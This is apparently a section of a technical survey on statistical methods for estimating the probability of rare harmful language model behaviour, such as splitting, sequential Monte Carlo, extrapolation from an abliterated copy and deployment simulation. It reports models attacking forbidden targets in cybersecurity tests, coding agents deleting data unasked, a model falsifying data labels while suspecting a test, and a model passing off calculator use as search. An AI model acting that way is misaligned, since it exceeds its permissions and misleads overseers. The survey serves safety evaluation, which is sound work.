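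## Can a rare event be reached in stages or by extrapolation?

An importance sampling proposal has to cover the whole event at once. Splitting reaches the event in steps, through a series of larger events that each contain the next. Extrapolation measures a behaviour under conditions that make it common and extends the trend to the target model.

### A small probability as a product of larger ones

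Suppose that every output has a numerical score and that the event consists of all outputs scoring at least τ. Choose rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ, the last of which is τ. An output that passes one threshold has also passed all the lower ones, so

μ = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ τ, given score ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

Statisticians call methods based on this product multilevel splitting, and engineers call one version subset simulation. Six steps with a probability of 0.1 each multiply to 10⁻⁶. If an evaluator draws 1,000 independent samples at each step, about 100 of them pass, and the squared relative standard error of that step's estimate is 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The squared errors of independent steps roughly add up, so the relative standard error of the product is

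√(6 × 0.009) ≈ 0.23.

These 6,000 samples therefore give a relative standard error of about 23% for a one-in-a-million event. Plain sampling would need roughly 18 million samples for the same precision.

| Event probability μ | Steps of 0.1 | Samples for a 10% error with ideal splitting | Plain samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 8,100 | 99,900 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 32,400 | 100 million |
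| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 72,900 | 100 billion |

The computation needed for ideal splitting grows with the square of the number of steps, while plain sampling needs ten times as much computation for each additional step.

### Dependent samples and yes-or-no judges

The calculation assumes that the evaluator can draw independent outputs from the part of the target model's distribution above each threshold, which nobody can do directly. In practice, the evaluator keeps the 100 outputs that passed, makes ten copies of each and alters the copies at random, using a rule that preserves that distribution. The altered copies still resemble their originals. If 1,000 of them carry only as much information as 100 independent samples, the squared error of each later step is ten times larger, and the relative standard error of the six-step estimate rises from 23% to roughly 70%.

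Copying can also lose a whole route to the event. Suppose μ is 10⁻⁶, routes A and B each contribute half of it, and small alterations never lead from one route to the other. Only one run in 2,000 has a route B output among its first 1,000 samples. All later samples descend from those, so nearly all the other runs return about half of μ, much like the two-route proposal in importance sampling.

A yes-or-no judge has no intermediate thresholds. Every miss scores zero, so the first step is the full event, and 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain no hit to copy. A judge with five grades, like the one Angell and colleagues used, has three thresholds up to its cut-off for harm, but none of the three steps is guaranteed to be easy.

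The ideal score for an unfinished output is g, the probability that the finished output will belong to the event, but g is impractical to compute. An evaluator could train a separate model to predict g from sampled outputs. But as Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out, only one in every 1/μ training samples would be a hit on average, so learning the score is itself a rare-event problem.

### Regrowing outputs from a random cut

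Dorman and colleagues avoid fixed thresholds by sampling from a series of increasingly biased distributions. If s(y) is an output's score and b is the strength of the bias, the biased or "tilted" distribution is

p_b(y) = p(y) × exp(b × s(y)) / Z(b),

where Z(b) is the unknown constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A larger b shifts probability towards high scores, while outputs with equal scores keep their relative probabilities.

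To sample from it, they use transition path sampling, a technique from chemistry:

1. Start with a complete output.
2. Cut it at a random token and let the target model write a new ending.
3. If the new version has a higher score, keep it.
4. If its score is lower by d, keep it with probability exp(−b × d), and otherwise return to the old version.

Steps 3 and 4 need a small correction for outputs that vary in length. In their conference slides, Dorman and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the prompt "The sky is" and a score for difficult text. Replacing "blue, radiant and dazzling" with "blue, radiant and cloudy" lowers the score from 2.26 to 0.91. At b = 0.1, the chain accepts this change with probability exp(−0.135) ≈ 0.87.

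They then pool the outputs from all the biased runs. If run j supplies a share aⱼ of the pool, an output's weight is

w(y) = 1 / Σ [aⱼ × exp(bⱼ × s(y)) / Z(bⱼ)], summed over the runs.

The target model's probability p(y) cancels, so the evaluator needs only the text and its score. The evaluator finds the constants Z(bⱼ) by solving a set of simultaneous equations, a procedure called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. In principle, this works on a model behind an API if the API can continue a partly written answer.

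The team tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, with one fixed prompt and continuations of 100 tokens. One of their scores was the automated readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences. They used ten strengths of bias in each direction, discarded the first 10% of each run and dropped any strength at which parallel chains disagreed. About 7 million of the 8 million regrown outputs remained, and they added 200,000 plain samples to the pool. These plain samples act as a defensive mixture that keeps every weight below about 36, so the main danger is that the chains never visit part of the tail.

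The pooled runs and plain sampling each generated about 400 million tokens, but the pooled runs reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower. The slides give the improvement as a factor of 10⁸. There are no independent reference values for the far tail. When the team compared full runs with half-length ones, some tail estimates changed by nearly 100%, so the team regards them as probably right to an order of magnitude.

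Many of the least readable sampled outputs were long repetitions, including one in which a character's name grew into dozens of copies of "ru". The model gave these texts a high probability although nothing like them appeared in its training stories. Counting repeated tokens takes little compute and could serve as a warning sign for this behaviour.

Readability changes gradually as a text changes, which helps guide the chain toward its target. The appearance of one particular token gives much less guidance. Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method on such events, using 1.38 times the computation of one Iterative Unalignment estimate, including training. It was accurate for moderately frequent events but found no hits for events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. For 10-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the same computation would produce about 64,000 plain samples, which would contain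 0.6 hits on average at μ = 10⁻⁵. The chain therefore stopped finding hits at about the same rarity as plain sampling would have. It used far less computation than in the TinyStories experiment, so longer chains might have found rarer events.

### Copying promising openings

Splitting can also be done in stages as the model writes its output. Suppose 1% of the answers to a request open with "Sure", one in ten of these is harmful, and no other answers are. The probability of a harmful answer is then μ = 0.001. A run of 1,000 plain samples contains one harmful answer on average, and the resulting estimate of μ has a relative standard error of about 100%.

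Now we pause all 1,000 answers after the first word. About ten start with "Sure", and together they represent 1% of the probability. We copy these until there are 500, give each copy a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, thin the other answers to 500, and raise their weights to compensate. When the model finishes the answers, about 50 of the copies are harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. The relative standard error is now about 34%. Nearly all of it comes from random variation in how many of the original 1,000 answers start with "Sure", and more copying can't reduce that variation.

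Sequential Monte Carlo automates this for many openings at once. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, adapted a version that uses a twist function ψ, a learned guess at how likely an opening is to lead to the desired kind of output. In its simplest form, for a rare event, it works as follows:

1. Extend each of N partial outputs by one token, using the target model.
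2. Give each a weight equal to its new value of ψ divided by its value before the extension.
3. Draw N partial outputs from this set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
4. Repeat until the outputs are complete, using the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, in place of ψ at the last step.
5. Multiply the average weights from all the steps to get the estimate of μ.

Earlier methods scored a partial output by what it already contained or by the next few tokens. A twist scores it by how the whole output might turn out, which is necessary when only the complete text determines whether the event has occurred. The ideal twist is g. A poor twist leaves the estimate unbiased as long as it never gives zero to a partial output that could lead to the event, but it can make the variance enormous. For example, if a twist gives a very low value to refusals that later turn into compliance, step 3 will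 nearly always delete them.

The twists also have to be learned. Zhao and colleagues train them by contrasting desired outputs with ordinary ones. Yang, Mittal and colleagues note that applying this directly to a rare yes-or-no event requires examples of the event, which the evaluator lacks. One remedy is to learn from easier events first, since outputs that pass a low threshold are common enough to serve as examples. Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng combined twists with levels in *Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models* (August 2026).

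The same four researchers and a fifth then developed a method without a learned twist, described in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At regular checkpoints, the method sorts partial outputs into groups and gives each group about the same number of places, as in the "Sure" example, without changing the group's total weight. All tokens come from the target model, and the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups. Good groups contain partial outputs with similar chances of reaching the event, because copying then wastes fewer places on unpromising ones.

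Early in an answer, a harmfulness score is a poor predictor of how the answer will end. The method therefore groups openings by the model's internal activations at first and by the score later. Tests on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M used 14,336 samples per run and 40 runs per method. The reference probability for one prompt was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
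|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 |
| Steered copies (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.62 |
| Weighted ensemble, groups by score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |

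Liu and colleagues report the efficiencies for their own method, and the same formula gives the efficiencies for the other two. The best version of the weighted ensemble does about as well as plain sampling does with twice as many samples, and every other method in the table does worse than plain sampling. These efficiencies are rough, because 40 runs are too few to measure such uneven estimates well.

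The averages are even weaker evidence of which method is most accurate. The average of 40 runs of the best version still has a standard error of about 25% of μ, and the reference value comes from only 13 hits in about a million plain samples, so an average within 4% of the reference is partly luck.

The team also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B complies with harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per run. For a request about illegal goods whose reference probability of compliance was 0.0025, the weighted ensemble's average over five runs was 0.0031, while twisted sequential Monte Carlo returned zero every time. For two other requests, with probabilities of 0.026 and 0.038, the weighted ensemble's estimates varied between runs at least as much as estimates from plain sampling would. Compliance with these two requests is common enough that 1,024 plain samples would contain 26 to 39 compliant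 responses.

The weighted ensemble has a more convincing advantage when the definition of harm changes after the run. Its weighted outputs represent the target model's whole distribution, so an evaluator can judge them again under a new rule. On another story prompt, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which made the event about seven times as likely. When they reused the existing outputs, the two proposal-based methods gave estimates that were about 60% off, because their proposals rarely produced the milder cases. The versions of the weighted ensemble that used activations stayed within about 2%.

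### Moving through activations instead of text

Text cannot change gradually, since replacing one token can alter everything after it. Parulekar and Liu instead apply splitting to a model's internal activations, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts. They study Wu and Hilton's problem, the probability that a random prompt makes a chosen token the model's top choice. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the event occurs when the score reaches zero. A sample that scores −3 is closer to the event than one that scores −12, so samples can be ranked even when none of them reaches zero.

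Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting collects final-layer activations from ordinary prompts and fits a distribution to them. At each level, it keeps the activations with the smallest gaps, copies them and moves the copies in small random steps. The gradient of the fitted distribution steers these steps towards typical activations, and the method rejects any step that falls below the current threshold. Multiplying the pass rates from all levels gives the estimate.

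The result is the event's probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the distribution that real prompts produce. A point in activation space may not correspond to any prompt. Parulekar and Liu rescale the activations to remove correlations, then treat the coordinates as independent, each with heavier tails than a normal distribution. Versions with normal tails had a median loss about five times higher during tuning.

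Parulekar and Liu tested models with one, two and four layers on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton's importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The activation method that recombines parts from different prompts avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Splitting had less systematic error, but its errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails of the activation distribution, which longer runs wouldn't correct.

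The importance samplers look much worse here than in Wu and Hilton's comparison. A likely reason is that Wu and Hilton's adjustment, described earlier, corrected estimates of zero.

### Subset simulation with text access only

RareTrap needs only the text of a model's responses, so it can be used on proprietary models, whose owners rarely provide logits or activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often random prompts trigger extremely long or repetitive answers. Both behaviours have a natural graded score, such as the number of tokens generated, so thresholds are easy to choose.

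RareTrap represents each prompt by 200 normally distributed numbers so that it can move gradually between prompts. A fixed formula turns these numbers into 40 points in a small open model's token embedding space, and the token nearest each point goes into the prompt. A small change in the numbers may replace only a few tokens. RareTrap then runs standard subset simulation with steps of 0.1.

For Qwen3-14B and prompts built from its own embeddings, the run went as follows:

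1. It drew 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers, all of at least 440 tokens.
2. It altered these to build a new set of 1,000 prompts whose answers had at least 440 tokens, and again kept the top 100, now with at least 645 tokens.
3. It built a third set in the same way, and 33.1% of its answers reached the limit of 20,000 tokens.
4. The estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331 = 0.00331, from 2,800 model calls.

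The last step jumps from 645 tokens to 20,000 because answers that run on for a while often never stop.

| Model | Source of the token embeddings | Estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 2,800 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0039 | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0093 | 2,800 |
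| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.013 | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.00034 | 3,700 |

In nearly all the GPT-5.4 answers that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used the whole budget, so the user would have seen no text. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a sign of how unusual those prompts are.

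The two Nemotron rows cover the same model and behaviour, but changing the prompt distribution changed the result by a factor of nearly 60. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. With one fixed source of embeddings, an evaluator can use the method to compare models on the same artificial prompts, but can't convert the resulting probabilities into a rate for real users.

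The gain from splitting is also moderate at these probabilities. For the Claude estimate, 3,700 plain samples would contain about 1.2 hits and have a relative standard error of 90%. Ideal splitting would reduce the error to about 17%, which plain sampling would need 28 times as many samples to match. Dependence between the altered prompts reduces that advantage.

In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval each time. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only within the range these comparisons cover. They also warn that ties can bias the result. If many answers have exactly the threshold length, more or fewer than 10% may pass, but the formula still multiplies by 0.1.

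### Extrapolating from a less safe model

When the judge answers only yes or no, an evaluator can create intermediate stages by changing the model. In the LessWrong post mentioned earlier, Pernice and Aranguri do this with a method they call Logit Path Extrapolation. It requires a second version of the target model that shows the behaviour often. They used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the internal direction that produces refusals. At every token, the method mixes the logits of the two:

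mixed logits = α × (original logits) + (1 − α) × (abliterated logits).

At α = 0 the mixture is the abliterated model, and at α = 1 it is the original. For harmful requests, Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, once the rate is below about 50%. They estimate a request's compliance rate as follows:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and go down in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers at each value, until at least half comply.
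2. Go back up from there, drawing between 13 and 100 answers at each value, until none comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extend it to α = 1.

For example, if the rate is 0.1 at α = 0.6 and 0.01 at α = 0.7, it falls tenfold per 0.1, and extending that trend to α = 1 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵. This requires no samples from the original model.

A simple case shows why the line may be nearly straight. If a model chose only between a complying token and a refusing one, the difference between their logits would change exactly linearly with α. That difference is the log odds of complying, which almost equals the log probability when the probability is small. Real answers involve many tokens and many ways to comply, so the straight line is an empirical finding, as Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge.

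The test used HarmBench requests with which the original model never complied in 100 answers. Each method had to separate the requests with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 from those with none. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen request from the second. Logit Path Extrapolation matched the AUROC of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers.

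The factor of 30 is good evidence that the method can pick out requests that deserve more testing. It doesn't show how close the estimated probabilities are to the true ones, because AUROC depends only on the ranking.

The method also beat a basic form of importance sampling, which drew whole answers from the abliterated model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. The result therefore doesn't show that extrapolation beats importance sampling with a well-chosen proposal.

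Small errors in the measured points grow as the line extends. With 100 answers per value of α, a rate of 0.01 means a single hit. If there had been two hits in the example above, the line would have reached 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁵. Stopping when no answers comply also biases the measured rates upward at the low end, because a point enters the fit only if it has at least one hit. This tends to flatten the line and raise the estimate.

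If the line bends, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose that the original model can also comply for a reason unrelated to refusals, such as misreading the request, and that this happens once in 10,000 answers at every value of α. At α = 0.6 and 0.7, this is too rare to notice beside rates of 0.1 and 0.01, so the fitted line still gives 10⁻⁵ at α = 1. The true rate there is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times higher. Sampling more answers at the same values of α would make the fitted line more precise, but its estimate would still be far too low.

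Importance sampling would use weights to correct each answer back to the target model. Extrapolation needs no such weights and works with any pass-or-fail test, but it relies on the shape of the curve. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to whole evaluation procedures, including multi-turn conversations. An evaluator could check for a bend in the curve by sampling directly from the original model, but at μ = 10⁻⁵ a 95% chance of even one hit would require about 300,000 samples.

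## What can an evaluator conclude about low-probability behaviour?

One confirmed harmful answer proves that a model can produce such answers, but it is little evidence of how often the model does so. An evaluator may want to show that a behaviour can occur, bound its probability from above or below, or estimate that probability. Each goal needs different evidence, and the evaluator's access to the model determines which methods can provide it.

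### Finding a behaviour and measuring its rate

Red-teamers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and keep the ones that work, so the success rate on those prompts doesn't carry over to ordinary use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that automated searches can also mislead, either by finding cases too rare ever to arise in practice or by missing a behaviour because they search the wrong kind of input.

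OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this kind. OpenAI gave models extremely hard cybersecurity puzzles and planted a second, easier target that they had no permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI chose the hardest puzzles and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, so the 55.4% figure doesn't estimate the rate in normal use. OpenAI also warns that Astra's result doesn't show that the model would respect limits elsewhere.

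What an evaluator can conclude from a harmful answer depends on how they found it. If a search finds one and the model's token probabilities multiply to 10⁻⁹, then μ for that prompt is at least 10⁻⁹. If a harmful answer instead appears once in 100 plain samples, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for μ has a lower bound of 0.00025, because a much rarer event would probably not have appeared.

### What each kind of access allows

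Each level of access in this table includes the methods of the levels above it.

| Access | Method | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Red-teaming | The behaviour exists |
| Text only | Plain sampling | An estimate if there are enough hits, an upper limit if there are none |
| Text only | Subset simulation with a graded score | An estimate for an artificial set of prompts |
| Token probabilities | Scoring one known text | The exact probability of that text, which is a lower bound on μ |
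| Token probabilities | Beam search | A lower bound on μ |
| Token probabilities | Averaging next-token probabilities over samples | An estimate for events that a known token completes |
| Weights | Importance sampling from a steered or trained copy | An estimate, if the copy covers the event |
| Weights | Extrapolation from a less safe copy | A ranking of prompts and a rough estimate |

For long answers, only plain sampling gives a useful upper limit on a behaviour's probability without any knowledge of how the behaviour might arise. If none of N samples shows the behaviour, that limit is about 3/N. Claims about much smaller probabilities rest on an assumption, usually that a proposal distribution covers the behaviour or that a trend continues.

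### The same request in other words

A precise result for one wording may not hold for another, as the paraphrases described earlier showed. For the request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues report these estimates of the probability of a harmful answer:

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
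| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |

Suppose users choose each of the 26 wordings equally often. Phi-4's average rate is then at least 0.0015/26, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵, even if the other 25 wordings never lead to harm. That is more than ten million times the estimate for the original wording. An evaluator who wants the average rate should therefore spread samples over many wordings before measuring any one precisely.

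Instructions to agents can matter as much. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst of a set of new queries. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose μ is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries has a μ above τ is

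1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 2% of the queries in an evaluation have μ above 0.1, then F(0.1) = 0.98, and 100 new queries have an 87% chance of including at least one with μ above 0.1. The researchers estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, and the predictions closely matched the other 70% at several thresholds.

This test is fairly easy because the random split appears to have been over paraphrases. With 25 paraphrases per request, almost every "unseen" query would be a new wording of a request already in the evaluation set. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any threshold above the highest μ in the evaluation, so evaluators can't use it to estimate the chance of queries worse than those already measured.

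### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues extrapolate beyond the highest value of μ measured. They define Q(n) as the value of μ that only one query in n exceeds. An evaluator with 1,000 queries can estimate Q(100) fairly well and Q(1,000) roughly, but the behaviour of a product that receives 100,000 queries also depends on Q(100,000).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that −ln Q(n) often falls as a power of n. To make the forecast, an evaluator takes the ten queries with the highest μ, plots ln(−ln μ) against the logarithm of each query's rank-based n, fits a straight line and extends it.

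For example, suppose that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a fall of one third for ten times as many queries. If the power law continues, it shrinks by another third each time:

| Queries n | Exponent | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |

The riskiest query among 100,000 would then have about a 1.7% chance of producing the behaviour, although the evaluation contained nothing much above 0.01%.

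The main experiment tested older Claude models on instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the team used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest μ among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest μ among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings.

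Over all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of them were off by at most one order, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

For these results, Jones and colleagues avoided sampling by writing one sentence of harmful instructions for each substance and computing the probability that the model would output exactly that sentence. That probability is only a lower bound on μ because it excludes every other wording of the same instructions, and the gap between it and μ may differ from query to query.

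As a check, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword. The largest values again followed roughly straight lines, and the forecasts of the highest μ were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. With so few answers per query, the smallest nonzero value they could observe was between 0.002 and 0.01. The check supports the straight-line trend for fairly common behaviour, but it doesn't show that one sentence can serve as a proxy for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶. Importance sampling could replace the proxy, as both teams suggest.

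The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same source as the evaluation queries. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals would violate that assumption.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid inventing prompts by reusing real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model labels each reply, and the share of flagged replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader measures the rate in real use.

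OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

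Forecasting that every rate will stay where it was for the previous model takes much less compute than simulation. In the preregistered test on GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat this no-change forecast overall. Nine of the 20 rates had changed by a factor of less than 1.5, which favours the no-change forecast, and the simulation was closer for only three of those. It was closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed more.

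Outside evaluators can use public conversations in place of a developer's private ones, which they don't have. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Deployment simulation is plain sampling over prompts and replies together, so it has the same difficulty with rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting with weights. This is importance sampling over prompts, and they leave it to future work. It would still miss failures that depend on a new ability nobody used in the old conversations.

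### Concentrating on the prompts that fail

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling over prompts for school mathematics problems. They varied the names and numbers in nine problem templates to get about 100,000 versions of each. A model failed on a version if the majority of several answers was wrong.

The failures were very unevenly spread. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on one template involved the fraction 2/7. The team used the cross-entropy method to learn which values led to failures, then sampled those values more often. They mixed in at least 10% uniform draws to cap the importance weights.

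The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with a majority vote over 16 answers, but it fell to about three on the same template with a vote over eight. Most other savings were between 1 and 17, because the method helps only when failures share a pattern that it can find. Like Wu and Hilton's sampler that treats each position separately, it would do badly on failures that depend on a combination of values.

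"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. The lowest failure rate that Kim and colleagues measured precisely was higher, around 10⁻⁴. For some models and templates, they saw no failures in a million draws and gave an upper limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence. But they reused a stored set of 16 to 40 answers for each version, so the draws weren't independent. A hundred thousand fresh votes without a failure would lower the limit only to 5.3 × 10⁻⁵.

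### Low rates in system cards

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document reporting the model's safety results, uses deployment simulation to estimate how often OpenAI's internal coding agents seriously misbehave, for example by deleting cloud data without asking. In 54,218 simulated tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) for such behaviour, compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for Astra is 0.043% to 0.088%, which is entirely below Sol's observed rate, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

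The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity, which covers misbehaviour as part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the upper limit on each model's rate of such misbehaviour is about 0.0055%, or one task in 18,000, provided that the monitor would detect it.

The safety organisation Apollo Research tested Astra on a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified them in none of 20,000 runs. That result would normally support an upper limit of 0.00015 on the probability of falsification under the second prompt. Apollo nevertheless considers the low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often reasoned that it was in a test.

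Some risk statements don't give a numerical rate. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents. Such a judgement can draw on evidence beyond any sample of outputs, but evaluators can't check it against a count of how often the behaviour occurred.

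### When the judge errs more often than the model

Kim and colleagues could compare each answer with a known solution. Most safety evaluations rely on a judge, whose mistakes can outnumber the real cases. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The rate of flags is then

sμ + f(1 − μ).

If the judge catches everything (s = 1) and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, ten million answers produce the following:

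| Event probability μ | True hits | False hits | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 990 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

In the last row there are 100 false hits for each true one.

More efficient sampling doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Importance sampling with this judge estimates the probability of a flag, so with enough samples it converges on 0.000101 rather than the behaviour's actual probability of 0.000001. Methods that search for flagged answers can increase the error, because the search also rewards answers that the judge flags by mistake.

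In principle, the evaluator can subtract the judge's false-positive rate f from the measured rate, but this requires a very precise estimate of f. Measuring f to within half of the true rate μ would take about 400 million answers known to be harmless. Having people read the 1,010 flagged answers is much easier. A second judge model could do some of this checking if it makes mistakes on different answers from the first. If it wrongly confirms 1% of the 1,000 false hits, ten of them will remain alongside the ten true ones.

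Reading the flagged answers can't reveal harmful answers that the judge missed. If the judge flags 80% of harmful answers (s = 0.8), the confirmed rate is 20% too low, and the missed cases make up two in ten million answers, too few to find by reading unflagged ones. An evaluator can instead estimate s from known harmful answers produced by red-teaming or by a steered copy of the model, although these may be easier for the judge to recognise than the target model's own rare failures.

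If a judge flags none of N answers, the upper limit on the behaviour's probability is 3/N divided by s, the fraction of real cases the judge catches. This limit holds even if the judge sometimes flags answers wrongly.

Every flag that Astra's monitor had raised at the highest severity was either a false positive or came from an artificial test of the monitor. An evaluator could therefore conclude little from a new flag at that level until someone had read the transcript.

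### Reasoning, agents and the settings of the real product

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains that could lead to it, so a single pass through the network no longer gives the probability of a known answer. Scoring the answer together with one chain gives a valid lower bound, but usually a tiny one.

Angell and colleagues explain how to extend importance sampling to models that write a chain of thought before answering. The weight covers both the chain and the answer, though the judge may look only at the answer. They tested only models without this kind of reasoning, and the weights become more uneven as outputs get longer. Plain sampling works the same way at any length, but longer samples take more compute.

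An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, so the evaluator also needs an environment for the agent to act in. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the evaluator wants to predict, so Williams and colleagues have another model imitate the tools. If the same imitator simulates the tools for both the proposal model and the target model, the probabilities of its responses cancel out of the importance weights. The resulting estimate applies to the imitated environment.

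Simulated tool responses can be convincing. Williams and colleagues asked a model which of two runs was real, and it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had access to the original run, the code and past tool responses, but only 11.6% of the time without them. However, a simulator can look realistic on average and still get rare responses wrong. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often trigger misbehaviour. If a behaviour occurs only after such a failure, and the simulator produces failures half as often as the real tools do, the estimate of μ will be half the true value.

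Differences in environment also affect forecasts for chat products. To find the source of their forecast errors, Williams and colleagues regenerated GPT-5.4's replies to its own real conversations, so that only the technical setup differed. Most of the largest errors came from that difference. If the setups had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the real product, and have since fixed it.

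An evaluator who has token probabilities can reweight samples drawn at temperature 1 without truncation to match a product that uses top-p, because those samples can include any output the product could produce. The evaluator can't do the reverse, because samples drawn with top-p give no information about the outputs that top-p removed.

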